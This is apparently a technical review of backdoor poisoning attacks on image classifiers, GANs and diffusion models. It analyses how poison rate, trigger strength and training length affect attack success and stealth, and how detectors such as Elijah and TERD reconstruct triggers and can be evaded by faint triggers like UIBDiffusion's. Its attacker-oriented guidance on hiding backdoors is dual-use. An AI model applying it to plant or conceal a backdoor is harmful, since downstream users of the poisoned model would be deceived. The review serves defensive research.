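*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) derives limits on a backdoor's performance without assuming an ideal model. The attacker can alter only the training data, adding the same trigger δ to a share p of the examples and giving them all the same label. The training data are therefore again a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. The poison rate, the trigger's length and direction, and the distribution of the clean data determine how well the attack works.

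For a classifier with two classes, their upper bound on the average error on triggered inputs can be written as

R_backdoor ≤ R_mix/p + C · (T/p)^α

R_mix is the model's average error on the poisoned mixture. T measures how far clean data spread in the trigger's direction. Each class has some share of clean examples that lie at least a quarter of the trigger's length from the class average in that direction, and T is the larger share. C is a constant, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the error is measured.

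The first term is the error on the mixture divided by the poison rate, so it is 20 times that error at a 5% poison rate and 200 times at 0.5%. The multiplier is this large because triggered inputs are such a small part of the mixture that a model can do badly on them and still have a low average error. The second term also grows as the poison rate falls, but it shrinks if the trigger moves poisoned examples further from the clean ones. The bound for clean inputs has 1 − p in place of p, so a 5% poison rate multiplies its first term by only 1.05. Both are upper bounds, and a given model may do much better.

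For a trigger of fixed length, the best direction is the one in which clean data vary least. In tests of BadNets on CIFAR-10, the share of triggered images that got the attacker's label rose from 87% to 99% as the trigger's pixel value increased from 15 to 30 (out of 255). If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, such as a corner pixel that is black in every clean image, a trigger in that direction succeeds however small it is.

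Wang and colleagues also prove for generative models that if clean inputs do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction works. They tested this on a diffusion model that draws handwritten digits from labels 0 to 9. They added a label "10" and paired it with sevens that had a square patch. The trained model drew both the patched sevens and the normal digits with an MSE below 0.01. This is an easy case because no clean example uses the label "10". The result may also help explain why a rare character in a prompt makes a good trigger. It does not cover BadDiffusion's trigger, because ordinary starting noise varies in every direction.

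The theory assumes that clean data become sparser with distance from the average in every direction, and that small changes in a prediction don't cause jumps in the loss. The results on when an attack succeeds also assume that a model learns the poisoned mixture about as efficiently as it would learn clean data, and that the poison rate stays fixed as the dataset grows. Wang and colleagues leave open whether an attack can succeed when its share of the data shrinks towards zero. The bounds don't include training time, so they can't be used to calculate how many epochs an attack needs.

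Other theories differ on how much poison is necessary. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) reviews earlier bounds, which range from a constant number of poisoned examples to a fixed share of the training set. It proves that one poisoned example can be enough for the simple models it studies.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how much stronger a trigger must be when there is less poison, using a small classifier on Gaussian data. If the classifier's internal features stay fixed during training, cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the features adapt to the data, as in modern networks, the trigger has to be only about 3.2 times as strong. In the idealised calculation above, the same hundredfold cut, from 5% to 0.05% poison with even odds, requires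 a trigger only 1.6 times as long.

However, too strong a trigger in the training data can weaken the backdoor. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, varied the trigger's strength in training while keeping it fixed in the test inputs. In their theory and in a neural network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, attack success rose to a peak and then fell as the training trigger got stronger, while accuracy on clean images increased. Very strong triggers make poisoned examples so easy to classify that their gradients almost vanish, and the model learns little from them.

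### Early evidence from classifiers and GANs

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) provided early evidence in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* that models learn a backdoor faster when there is more poison. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with nine attacks at a 10% poison rate. For every attack, the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones during the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs. They then ran BadNets at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and the loss on poisoned examples fell faster at higher rates.

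The BadNets result is consistent with the mixed loss, but it doesn't separate the effect of the poison rate from the effect of the number of poisoned exposures. On CIFAR-10, one epoch contains 500 poisoned exposures at a 1% rate and 5,000 at 10%. Plotting loss against poisoned exposures instead of epochs would show whether a higher rate has any effect beyond adding exposures.

Faster learning doesn't necessarily raise the success rate much. Li and colleagues found that four of six attacks already succeeded nearly 100% of the time at a 0.5% poison rate. In text classifiers, *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) found that success on IMDB film reviews levelled off at a poison rate of 1% or 2%. On two other datasets, it levelled off at poison rates above 5%, and on one of these, which contained hate speech, it was still only about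 60% at a 10% poison rate.

Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. A GAN trains one network to turn random numbers into images and another to tell those images from real ones. Their simplest attack added target images to the training set. It needed at least 10% poison to reproduce the target reasonably well, and at that level normal output got worse and training became unstable.

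This conflict arises because adding target images to the training data does not connect them with any trigger. In theory, a GAN trained on 10% target images produces the target about one time in ten for every user, with or without the trigger. Rawat and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the loss to the sum of a term for normal output and a term for the target, with an adjustable weight on the second. A larger weight improved the target but distorted normal images more, much as a higher p would, but any weight between 1 and 100 gave an effective attack. On CIFAR-10, one version of this method reproduced the target almost exactly and had an FID of 51.5, compared with 51.4 for the clean model. An attacker who controls the loss can therefore avoid most of the conflict that Rawat and colleagues found with plain data poisoning.

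### Why a stronger backdoor might be easier to notice

Before Truong and Le's paper, Li and colleagues had already claimed that a stronger backdoor in a classifier is easier to detect. There are several possible reasons, but for generative models they are hypotheses that need testing.

One hypothesis is that more poison gives an inspector more to find. An inspector who checks 100 random training examples and recognises poison on sight has a 39% chance of finding at least one poisoned example at a 0.5% poison rate, and over 99% at 5%. *Strategic Sample Selection* gives the same reason for keeping the rate low. More poison may also make automatic checks easier. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) measured how much information a classifier's internal features retained about its inputs. With few poisoned examples, the target class looked almost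 the same as clean classes on this measure. This hypothesis matters mainly for a contributor, and it applies only to the poison rate, because training for more epochs doesn't change how much poison is in the dataset.

Another hypothesis is that a stronger backdoor shifts the model further from its clean state, which makes the backdoor easier to detect. Two defences for classifiers offer some support. Li and colleagues use the rapid fall in loss to pick out likely poisoned examples during training, then train the model to unlearn them. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a decoy branch to the network to absorb the backdoor, and the branch does so faster at higher poison rates. But the decoy defence still worked well at a 1% rate, and both defences require control of the training, which somebody who downloads a finished generator doesn't have. The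 shift may also stop growing once the model has learned the target, in which case further training wouldn't make the backdoor easier to find.

A stronger backdoor could also damage normal output. The mixed loss gives clean examples less weight as p rises, but the reduction is small at the usual rates, from 95% at 5% poison to 90% at 10%. In Seddik and Seddik's model, the loss of clean accuracy is at most proportional to p² when p is small. *Strategic Sample Selection* also found little change in clean accuracy between 0.5% and 10% poison. These results are for classifiers, and a generator could lose image quality in ways that accuracy does not measure. Longer training adds clean exposures as well as poisoned ones, so it could improve normal output unless the model starts to overfit.

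More poison and a stronger trigger both strengthen a backdoor, but more poison may make the target more likely to leak into normal output, while a stronger trigger may make this less likely. In the idealised calculation, with 5% poison and a trigger of length 2, a typical ordinary input has odds of about 1 to 140 of looking poisoned. Doubling the poison rate raises the odds to about 1 to 66, while doubling the trigger's length instead lowers them to about 1 to 57,000.

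Rawat and colleagues prove that some inputs close to the trigger must produce abnormal images if the trigger is within the range of normal inputs, the target is clearly different from normal images and the generator's output changes continuously with its input. The chance of drawing such an input can be extremely small, and in their example with 128 random numbers as input it is 2⁻¹²⁸. Nobody would come across the target by chance, but a search that used prior knowledge of the target's appearance recovered it from most of their backdoored generators.

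## BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion: what changing the poison rate and the training length did

BadDiffusion (2022) and VillanDiffusion (2023) gave early measurements of how poison rate and training time affect a backdoored diffusion model. Chou and colleagues describe BadDiffusion as the first study of backdoor attacks on such models, and *TrojDiff* (2023), from the same conference, makes a similar claim for its own attack. BadDiffusion is especially useful here because its tables cover seven poison rates and, for some of them, five training lengths.

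### How the attacks redirect the noise

In BadDiffusion, a poisoned example starts as the target y. Instead of fading into ordinary noise, it drifts towards r, a training image with the trigger pasted in:

x′ₜ = √ᾱₜ · y + (1 − √ᾱₜ) · r + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The mixture is nearly all target at the first step and the trigger image r covered in noise at the last. The network learns to reverse this process. It is trained to predict only the noise for a clean example, and the noise plus a multiple of r for a poisoned one. With a poisoned input, each step of generation therefore removes some noise and some of r, and moves closer to the target. The sampler, the program that runs these steps, needs no changes.

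This works with the original sampler, which adds a little fresh noise after each step. Many faster samplers add none, so the starting noise determines the whole path to the final image. Chou and colleagues tried BadDiffusion with three of these at a 10% poison rate, using a stop sign as both trigger and target. The MSE was 0.009 with the original sampler but about 0.13 with the faster ones, hardly better than a clean model's 0.15.

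In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou and colleagues explain the failure mathematically. A sampler that adds no noise moves only half as far in response to each of the network's estimates as one that adds noise, so the network has to learn a multiple of r that is twice as large. Their general formula adjusts this multiple to the sampler, and BadDiffusion is a special case of the formula.

The formula also covers models that add noise in other ways. Score-based models keep the image at full strength while adding more and more noise, and latent diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image.

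### Seven poison rates

Most of BadDiffusion's experiments start from a clean model that Google trained on CIFAR-10. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned it for 50 epochs at each poison rate, replacing clean examples with poisoned ones. They used two triggers, a grey box and a stop sign, each 14 pixels wide in a 32 × 32 image. Each trigger had five targets, including a hat, a shoe and a simpler image labelled "Corner". The table gives the lowest and highest results, averaged over three runs. The clean model had an FID of 14.83 before fine-tuning.

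| Poison rate | Poisoned exposures | SSIM with the target, all ten pairs | FID, grey box | FID, stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 125,000 | 0.27–0.65 | 8.2–9.9 | 8.1–8.8 |
| 10% | 250,000 | 0.92–0.99 | 8.4–11.0 | 7.4–7.8 |
| 20% | 500,000 | 0.99–1.00 | 8.1–12.9 | 7.7–8.4 |
| 30% | 750,000 | 1.00 | 8.2–14.8 | 7.5–8.1 |
| 50% | 1,250,000 | 1.00 | 8.4–20.1 | 7.7–8.1 |
| 70% | 1,750,000 | 1.00 | 9.0–28.5 | 7.4–7.9 |
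| 90% | 2,250,000 | 1.00 | 12.3–55.4 | 7.2–8.0 |

At a 5% poison rate, the MSE was still between 30% and 68% of the clean model's error on the same target, which doesn't support Chou and colleagues' conclusion that 5% is enough in most cases. If every output were either a perfect copy of the target or as wrong as a clean model's, between about a third and two-thirds of the outputs would have failed. An attacker could hardly call this reliable, although the real outputs may have been less clear-cut, and the paper gives averages instead of a success rate.

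The attack works well at poison rates of 10% and above. Raising the rate from 5% to 10% reduced the MSE by a factor of 7 to 46, depending on the trigger and target. At 20% the copies of the target were almost perfect, so more poison could improve them very little.

### Can longer training replace poison?

Chou and colleagues also measured the grey-box attack after every 10 epochs at poison rates of 5%, 20% and 50%. These results let us compare runs with the same number of poisoned exposures. The table adds the 10% result from the experiment above.

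| Poisoned exposures | Poison rate | Epochs | SSIM, hat | SSIM, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5% | 40 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 100,000 | 20% | 10 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 125,000 | 5% | 50 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 250,000 | 10% | 50 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 250,000 | 50% | 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 500,000 | 20% | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500,000 | 50% | 20 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The number of exposures predicts these results fairly well. The attack is unreliable with about 100,000 exposures, whether the poison rate is 5% or 20%. It works with 250,000 at both 10% and 50%, although the 10% run is five times as long. Within this range, an attacker can make up for a lower poison rate by training longer.

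At a 20% poison rate, the model needed 20 epochs to reproduce the hat well. After 10 epochs, the SSIM was only 0.61 and the MSE was about a third of the clean model's, while after 20 the SSIM reached 0.97. Chou and colleagues also say that 10 epochs are enough at this poison rate, but their results show that only at 50%.

At equal exposures, the longer run with less poison usually did slightly better. Longer runs have more gradient steps and more clean examples, either of which might help. But the differences are small compared with the variation between experiments. For the hat at 5% poison and 50 epochs, the SSIM is 0.68 in this series and 0.31 in the comparison of poison rates, although the settings appear to be the same. At 20% poison and 50 epochs, both experiments give 1.00. Results near the point where the attack starts to work are evidently much less stable than results well above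 it.

#### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

Chou and colleagues also trained the model from scratch for 400 epochs with the grey-box trigger, which further tests whether longer training can make up for a lower poison rate. At a 5% poison rate, this gives a million exposures to poisoned examples, eight times as many as fine-tuning for 50 epochs.

| Poison rate | Target | SSIM, fine-tuned | SSIM, from scratch | FID, fine-tuned | FID, from scratch |
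|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Corner | 0.42 | 1.00 | 9.9 | 18.1 |
| 5% | Hat | 0.31 | 1.00 | 8.5 | 18.0 |
| 20% | Corner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.9 | 22.0 |
| 20% | Hat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.9 | 19.5 |
| 50% | Corner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20.1 | 31.7 |
| 50% | Hat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.3 | 24.6 |

Chou and colleagues prefer fine-tuning because it takes an eighth of the epochs, produces a lower FID and has a "comparable" MSE. That is a reasonable summary at 20% and 50% poison, but at 5% the MSE was more than a thousand times higher after fine-tuning than after the long training. An attacker limited to 5% poison would get a far more reliable backdoor from the long training, but worse normal images.

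The result suggests that a 5% poison rate can be enough if training lasts long enough. It doesn't prove that exposures alone made the difference, because the fine-tuned model had already learned to treat every input as ordinary noise, while the reset model learned both tasks together. Chou and colleagues also ran the training from scratch only once per setting.

#### Larger triggers and larger images

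A larger trigger can also make up for a low poison rate. Chou and colleagues varied the trigger's size, apparently at a 5% poison rate, since their results for the usual size closely match those at 5%. Widening the grey box from 14 to 18 pixels raised the SSIM from 0.31–0.62 to 0.89–0.94 and slightly lowered the FID. A box 4 pixels wide gave an SSIM of at most 0.41. The stop sign showed no such steady trend, although its smallest version was again the worst for most targets.

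The 14-pixel box was probably strong enough for 5% poison. It covers 588 pixel values, so a shift of 0.2 in each would give it a length of 4.8, and in the idealised calculation for pure noise, the length needed at that poison rate is less than 3. Training from scratch succeeded, which also suggests that 50 epochs were too few for the network to learn the trigger. A larger box may be easier to learn, but it is also easier to see.

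Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model for 100 epochs on CelebA-HQ images of 256 × 256 pixels. A 20% poison rate lowered the MSE from 0.385 to 0.003 for the eyeglasses and the cat, but only from 0.252 to 0.066 for the grey box and the hat, which needed a 30% rate to reach 0.001. They report that 20% is enough, but that holds only for the first pair. Each result comes from a single run.

Poisoning 20% of 30,000 images and training for 100 epochs gives 600,000 exposures to poisoned images. Lin and colleagues poisoned 50% of the same dataset and trained for 50 epochs, which gives 750,000 exposures, but their attempt was unsuccessful. The number of exposures therefore can't explain every difference between laboratories. The batch size, trigger, target and other training choices may matter as much.

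### Other samplers and other models

For VillanDiffusion, Chou and colleagues fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 model for 100 epochs and tested it with samplers that add no fresh noise. They conclude that about 10% poison is sufficient, which is true for some targets. With the stop sign and the UniPC sampler, the SSIM at 10% ranged from 0.75 for the corner to 0.97 for a shifted copy of the stop sign. At 20%, it was at least 0.94 for all five targets.

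Doubling the epochs to 100 did not make 5% poison sufficient for VillanDiffusion. This gave 250,000 exposures, the number at which BadDiffusion succeeded, but VillanDiffusion's SSIM with UniPC was between 0.13 and 0.86. The number of exposures that works for one attack may therefore be too low for another. VillanDiffusion uses a different loss and sampler, and Chou and colleagues trained it at lower numerical precision, so we can't tell from this comparison which change was responsible.

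Other models required much more of both poison and training:

| Model and dataset | Training with the backdoor | Poison reported as successful | Effect on FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion model, CIFAR-10 | 100 epochs | about 10% | lower than the clean model's |
| Standard diffusion model, CelebA-HQ | 1,500 epochs | 20% | 25% to 85% higher |
| Latent diffusion model, CelebA-HQ | 2,000 epochs | 70% with the stop sign and hat | at most about 7% higher with the eyeglasses and cat, even at 90% |
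| Score-based model, CIFAR-10 | 46,875 steps | 70% "augment rate", for a 70% success rate | 12.7% higher |

For the score-based model in the last row, Chou and colleagues added examples containing only the trigger, with no ordinary image behind it. The 70% is the number of these examples divided by the size of the original dataset, so it is not a poison rate. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images, so they added 35,000 examples. If these were the only poisoned examples, they made up 41% of the enlarged dataset. Training processed six million examples in total, so about 2.5 million would have been poisoned. That is ten times as many as when BadDiffusion made good copies, yet the attack still failed 30% of the time.

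One possible reason is that the trigger is fainter in a score-based model. The noise in such a model eventually becomes much larger than an image's pixel values, but the trigger stays the same size. In the idealised calculation, a trigger that is weaker relative to the noise needs more poison. Chou and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they trained the underlying model themselves, so other differences may have contributed.

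More poison also made BadDiffusion harder to remove in one test. Chou and colleagues disrupted the backdoor by limiting pixel values to the normal range at every step of generation, which hardly affected normal images. For the grey box and the corner, the SSIM after this treatment was 0.25 at 5% poison, 0.46 at 50% and 0.77 at 90%. With VillanDiffusion, they found that the treatment failed against most samplers and made normal images worse.

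### Does more poison harm normal images?

In BadDiffusion's experiments, backdoored models often generated normal images with a better (lower) FID than the clean model's, but they had also trained for 50 or 100 more epochs. On CIFAR-10, the FID was below the clean model's 14.83 for all ten trigger-target pairs at poison rates up to 30%. On CelebA-HQ, it fell from 8.43 to about 7.5 even at 50% poison. The CIFAR-10 FID compares a model's output with the same images it trains on, so the extra training could lower the score by itself.

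As a control for the extra training, Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model for 50 epochs. They report its FID as about 28.59 and call this better than the original model's 14.83, although a lower FID is better. If the number is correct, clean training almost doubled the FID while poisoned training nearly halved it, which is hard to believe. It may be a misprint for 8.59, which would fit their description and the other results, but this is only a guess.

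Comparing poisoned models after the same number of epochs avoids the problem. The next table gives the FID for the grey-box trigger.

| Target | Epochs | 5% poison | 20% poison | 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 10 | 16.9 | 18.1 | 18.9 |
| Hat | 30 | 12.3 | 15.1 | 15.5 |
| Hat | 50 | 8.7 | 9.1 | 10.8 |
| Corner | 10 | 17.5 | 20.6 | 40.4 |
| Corner | 30 | 14.9 | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| Corner | 50 | 10.0 | 13.4 | 20.6 |

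More poison raised the FID in every row and in the measurements at 20 and 40 epochs, while longer training generally lowered it. Both changes strengthened the backdoor, but they had opposite effects on the quality of normal images. The improvement over the original model probably came from the extra training, with the poison reducing the benefit.

Raising the poison rate from 5% to 50% also worsened the models trained from scratch, with FID rising from 18.1 to 31.7 for the corner and from 18.0 to 24.6 for the hat. However, poisoned examples replaced clean ones, so the number of clean exposures over 400 epochs fell from 19 million to 10 million. Some of the harm may come from this loss of clean examples, which an attacker could avoid by adding poison to the complete dataset. *TrojDiff*, which adds data in this way, reports almost no loss in normal quality on CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

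The harm depends heavily on the trigger and target. At 90% poison, the FID was 55.4 for the grey-box trigger with the corner target, 12.3 for the grey box with the shoe, and below 8 for the stop sign with every target. The stop-sign models did no worse at 90% than at 5%, although only 5,000 clean images remained in their training set. Chou and colleagues suggest that simple triggers make training more likely to collapse and that complex targets protect against overfitting, but they used only two triggers, too few to test this properly. Lin and colleagues found that normal images got considerably worse at 90% poison, which resembles the grey-box results but not the stop-sign ones.

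VillanDiffusion reports that poisoning had a small effect on normal images, even with the stop sign trigger. With the hat target and the UniPC sampler, the clean model had an FID of 11.15, while the backdoored models had FIDs of 8.9 at 5% poison, 9.5 at 50%, 10.1 at 70% and 12.1 at 90%. Of these models, only the one at 90% scored worse than the clean model. Among the backdoored models, which all trained for the same time, the FID still rose by about a third between 5% and 90%.

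For the original sampler, VillanDiffusion's tables give the clean model's FID as 14.83 for two targets, 11.52 for two others and 11.16 for the fifth. These values should be identical, because a clean model has no target. The backdoored models scored below all three, but how much they improved on the clean model depends on which value is correct.

The CelebA-HQ results also give reason to doubt that longer training always improves normal images. BadDiffusion lowered the FID after 100 epochs, while VillanDiffusion raised it by at least 25% after 1,500. Chou and colleagues think even more training would help. The two experiments used different batch sizes and samplers, so training length may not explain the difference.

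### What happens when training stops early

*How to Backdoor Consistency Models?* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2024) provides a better comparison with clean training. A consistency model turns noise into an image in a single step instead of hundreds. Wang and Kantarcioglu made backdoored versions by fine-tuning either an ordinary diffusion model or an existing consistency model. Their poison rate is the fraction of training time spent on the backdoor. At each training step, they choose at random whether to use a clean image or the target.

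In the experiments that started from a diffusion model, Wang and Kantarcioglu measured every model after about 61 passes over CIFAR-10, so the clean model (0% poison) appears to have had as much training as the others. The FID rose with the poison rate and was about 20% higher at 40% poison than at 0%, so poison did not improve normal images here. The MSE on the target fell. Models that started from a consistency model followed a similar pattern. They ran each poison rate only once, so small differences between neighbouring rates may be due to chance.

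They also report that 5% poison was enough. That is about 154,000 exposures, not many more than the 125,000 at which BadDiffusion was unreliable. Their default trigger may explain the difference. It is a fixed sample of random noise that covers the whole image, so its norm is far larger than that of the 14-pixel box, even though it looks like ordinary starting noise. It also grows in proportion to the noise during training and doesn't become faint at the last steps. However, Wang and Kantarcioglu calculated the MSE from only 64 images, too few to reveal occasional failures.

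Wang and Kantarcioglu's results on FFHQ, a set of face photographs, suggest that short training can make a backdoor more noticeable. They started from a clean consistency model and inspected its normal images as they added the backdoor. The images got worse early in training and later recovered, so an attacker who stopped as soon as the backdoor worked might publish a model that generates visibly poor faces. They saw no such decline on the smaller CIFAR-10 images.

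BadDiffusion shows a similar pattern in its FIDs. After 10 epochs, Chou and colleagues measured FIDs between 16.9 and 40.4, all worse than the original model's 14.83. After 50 epochs, five of the six were better than the original, the exception being the corner at 50% poison. If stealth means normal-looking output, longer training made these backdoors stealthier as well as stronger, contrary to the general claim that more training makes a backdoor easier to notice. FIDs don't measure whether a detector could find the backdoor in the finished model. Chou and colleagues' own early attempt at detection showed no consistent relation to the poison rate.

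The evidence from FFHQ is weaker because Wang and Kantarcioglu judged the decline and recovery from sample images and give no FIDs for that dataset. The backdoor may not have caused the decline. Their training method starts with an easier task, estimating the clean image directly from a noisy one, and gradually introduces the full requirements of a consistency model. Returning a finished consistency model to the easier task could blur its images for a while even without poison. Running the same training on clean data would show whether it does.

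## UIBDiffusion: a less visible trigger and what the detectors found

A defender who examines a published model itself may find the backdoor even if the model's normal images look fine. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) presents what it describes as the first method for detecting and removing backdoors in diffusion models. The method uses trigger inversion, which attempts to reconstruct an unknown trigger from the suspect model. Detection requires the model's parameters but no training data, so it suits a user who downloaded a model from a stranger.

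### How Elijah and TERD reconstruct a trigger

Elijah uses the same shift in the average noise that makes these attacks work. For ordinary noise, the network's estimates average about zero. For noise shifted by a trigger τ, An and colleagues assume that the average is a multiple of τ. Elijah therefore searches for the τ that minimises

‖average of M(ε + τ, T) − λτ‖

where M is the network, ε is fresh random noise, T is the noisiest step and λ is a fixed number. An and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gave the best detection on a subset of their models.

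The search returns some pattern for every model, even a clean one, so Elijah then tests the pattern by adding it to 16 samples of noise and generating an image from each. A backdoored model should produce nearly the same image each time. A clean model usually produces varied images of poor quality, because it has never trained on shifted noise. Elijah classifies the model by how much the images differ from one another and how noisy they are.

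Mo, Huang and colleagues argue in *TERD* (2024) that a fixed λ can fail because the correct multiple depends on the attack. At the noisiest step, the correct multiple is close to 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff, so 0.5 is a compromise. They also point out that TrojDiff can have many target images, in which case a backdoored model's triggered images won't look alike.

TERD doesn't need to know the multiple. It tests a candidate trigger r with two separate noise samples, ε₁ and ε₂. If r is the real trigger, the network's estimate differs from the actual noise by the same multiple of r both times, and subtracting one difference from the other cancels it. TERD therefore minimises

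‖[F(x₁) − ε₁] − [F(x₂) − ε₂]‖ − λ‖r‖

where F is the network and x₁ and x₂ are the two triggered inputs. Here λ is a small weight that rewards longer triggers, because otherwise the search could settle on no trigger at all. The inputs also contain a trace of the target image, which the defender doesn't know. At the noisiest steps this trace is negligible, so TERD first puts random noise in the target's place and then uses a fast sampler to refine the estimate.

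TERD can use the reconstructed trigger to test individual inputs or the whole model. For an input, it checks whether the starting noise fits the ordinary distribution or the shifted one. For a model, it calculates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. If both are normal distributions with the same spread, the KL divergence is ‖r‖²/2, so halving the length of the trigger r reduces the divergence to a quarter.

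Truong and Le's PureDiffusion (2025) also uses trigger inversion and tries to make the reconstruction more accurate.

### Results against visible triggers

In December 2023, An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean models and 296 with backdoors from BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion. They trained a classifier on clean models and on models backdoored by a different attack from the one under test. Its accuracy was 98% to 100% for every combination of attack and model. They also tried flagging models whose values fell below simple thresholds, set so that 5% of the clean training models would fall below them. Detection accuracy with this method was 92% to 100%.

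The false positive rate is uncertain because An and colleagues used 80% of the clean models for training, which left only about 30 for testing. Even if Elijah flagged none of the 30, its actual false positive rate could be nearly 10%.

Mo and colleagues reported in 2024 that TERD had true positive and true negative rates of 100% on datasets of several image sizes. They say it also worked well at different poison rates and trigger sizes.

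### What UIBDiffusion changed

*UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the recognisable picture that earlier attacks used as a trigger with a faint, unstructured pattern. The paper, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, calls this the first imperceptible backdoor attack on diffusion models, although *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* had appeared in June 2024.

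To measure how much each trigger changes an image, Han and colleagues used the l₂ distance, which combines the changes to all the pixel values.

| Dataset | Measure | UIBDiffusion | Earlier trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Length | 1.80 | 6.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest change to a pixel value | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| CelebA-HQ | Length | 12.74 | 19.84 |
| CelebA-HQ | Largest change to a pixel value | 0.05 | 0.80 |

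On both datasets, the largest change is less than a tenth of what it was before. The length falls by a factor of 3.5 on CIFAR-10 but only 1.6 on CelebA-HQ, where tiny changes to nearly 200,000 pixel values add up. A viewer would mainly notice the size of the individual changes, but a statistical test can add them all up.

#### Success and image quality

Han and colleagues compared UIBDiffusion with BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion by fine-tuning the same CIFAR-10 model for 50 epochs. At a 5% poison rate, UIBDiffusion had an SSIM of 0.98 with the target, while both older attacks had 0.69. Its success rate was 100%, compared with 56% for VillanDiffusion, though Truong and Le later measured a lower rate for UIBDiffusion. At a 20% poison rate, BadDiffusion's SSIM also reached 0.99, so the advantage is confined to low poison rates.

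UIBDiffusion needed less training when more of the data was poisoned. With a shoe as the target image, it reached a 100% success rate within 40 epochs at a 10% poison rate and within 10 epochs at 70%. As with BadDiffusion's grey box, a stronger trigger could make up for a lower poison rate. A stronger version of UIBDiffusion's pattern worked at a rate of only 2%, although some of the copies of the target were poor.

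The quality of normal images dropped only at high poison rates. For the shoe, the FID was 20.3 without poison, between 19.0 and 19.9 at rates from 5% to 20%, 22.8 at 50% and 38.0 at 90%. An attacker who needs only 5% would have no reason to use the rates that reduce quality.

The attack did much worse on a score-based model, where the noise grows far larger than the image. Its success rate was 12% at 50% poison, 29% at 70% and 34% at 90%. It reached 82% only at 98% poison, and by then the FID had risen from 24.2 to 73.3. VillanDiffusion reached 70% success at a reported poison rate of 70%, where UIBDiffusion reached 29%, although Han and colleagues say that UIBDiffusion's result at 98% beats VillanDiffusion's. The two papers may calculate the rate differently, but the gap at 70% is consistent with fainter triggers needing more poison.

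#### Is the trigger as faint as it looks?

The reported length on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with the reported success. If the pattern shifts the starting noise by a length of 1.80, ordinary and triggered noise overlap so much that any model that produces the attacker's target for 99% of triggered inputs must also produce it for at least 70% of ordinary ones. Its FID would then be very poor.

The units may explain part of this. If Han and colleagues measured brightness from 0 to 1 while the model uses −1 to 1, the trigger's length doubles to 3.6. At that length, the model would still produce the target for at least 10% of ordinary inputs. Getting below 1% would require a length of about 4.7, so the pattern added to the noise was probably stronger than the distances between images suggest. This calculation is not from the paper, and counting the targets among the normal images would test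 it.

### Does a higher poison rate make detection easier?

In Han and colleagues' table, whether Elijah detected a backdoor depended on the trigger, not the poison rate. Elijah detected BadDiffusion at all seven poison rates tested, from 5% to 90%, and UIBDiffusion at none of them. Han and colleagues write that higher poison rates usually make a backdoor easier to detect, but these results don't show that.

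A table of yes-or-no verdicts could easily hide an effect of the poison rate. BadDiffusion may have been much easier for Elijah to detect at 90% than at 5%, or UIBDiffusion may have come closer to being flagged at one rate than another. The underlying measurements from several models at each rate would show whether either happened.

The BadDiffusion detection results come from An and colleagues' paper. Elijah detected the attack even at a 5% poison rate, where it was often unreliable in Chou and colleagues' experiments. Lowering the poison rate apparently made BadDiffusion less reliable before it provided any protection from Elijah.

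In Truong and Le's *Dual-Purpose Framework*, by contrast, both Elijah and TERD had difficulty reconstructing triggers at poison rates around 10% and did better at higher rates. The two results may be compatible, because An and colleagues found that the reconstructed trigger usually differed from the real one but still activated the backdoor. A rough reconstruction can therefore be enough to detect a backdoored model. A higher poison rate might improve the reconstruction without changing a detection result that was already correct.

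#### Did Elijah really miss UIBDiffusion?

Han and colleagues give stronger evidence that UIBDiffusion survived Elijah's removal step than that it escaped detection. After the removal step, the attack's success rate was still 100% at every poison rate. The trigger Elijah reconstructed didn't activate the backdoor, so training the model to ignore it had no effect on the real trigger. Removal worked against a stop-sign trigger in the same experiments, so the failure doesn't seem to come from a faulty implementation of Elijah.

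Two details cast some doubt on the detection result:

- Elijah is designed to attempt removal only after it has flagged a model. Han and colleagues report that removal changed the FID of the UIBDiffusion models by up to 14.85, so either they ran it on models that Elijah had passed, or Elijah had flagged them.
- Their appendix says that Elijah could "successfully detect" the UIBDiffusion trigger at a 10% poison rate, though it could not reconstruct it. This may be careless wording, but it contradicts the table.

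A warning would give a user who has downloaded the model enough reason to delete it, even if nobody could repair it.

Han and colleagues suggest that small, unstructured noise is difficult for Elijah and TERD to reconstruct. A small visible trigger doesn't cause the same difficulty. An and colleagues detected TrojDiff at every trigger size they tried, down to a white square of 3 × 3 pixels, which covers very little of the image but changes those pixels a lot. UIBDiffusion's trigger is both fainter and less regular than the square, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains why it evaded detection by Elijah.

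#### The unusual labels in the TERD results

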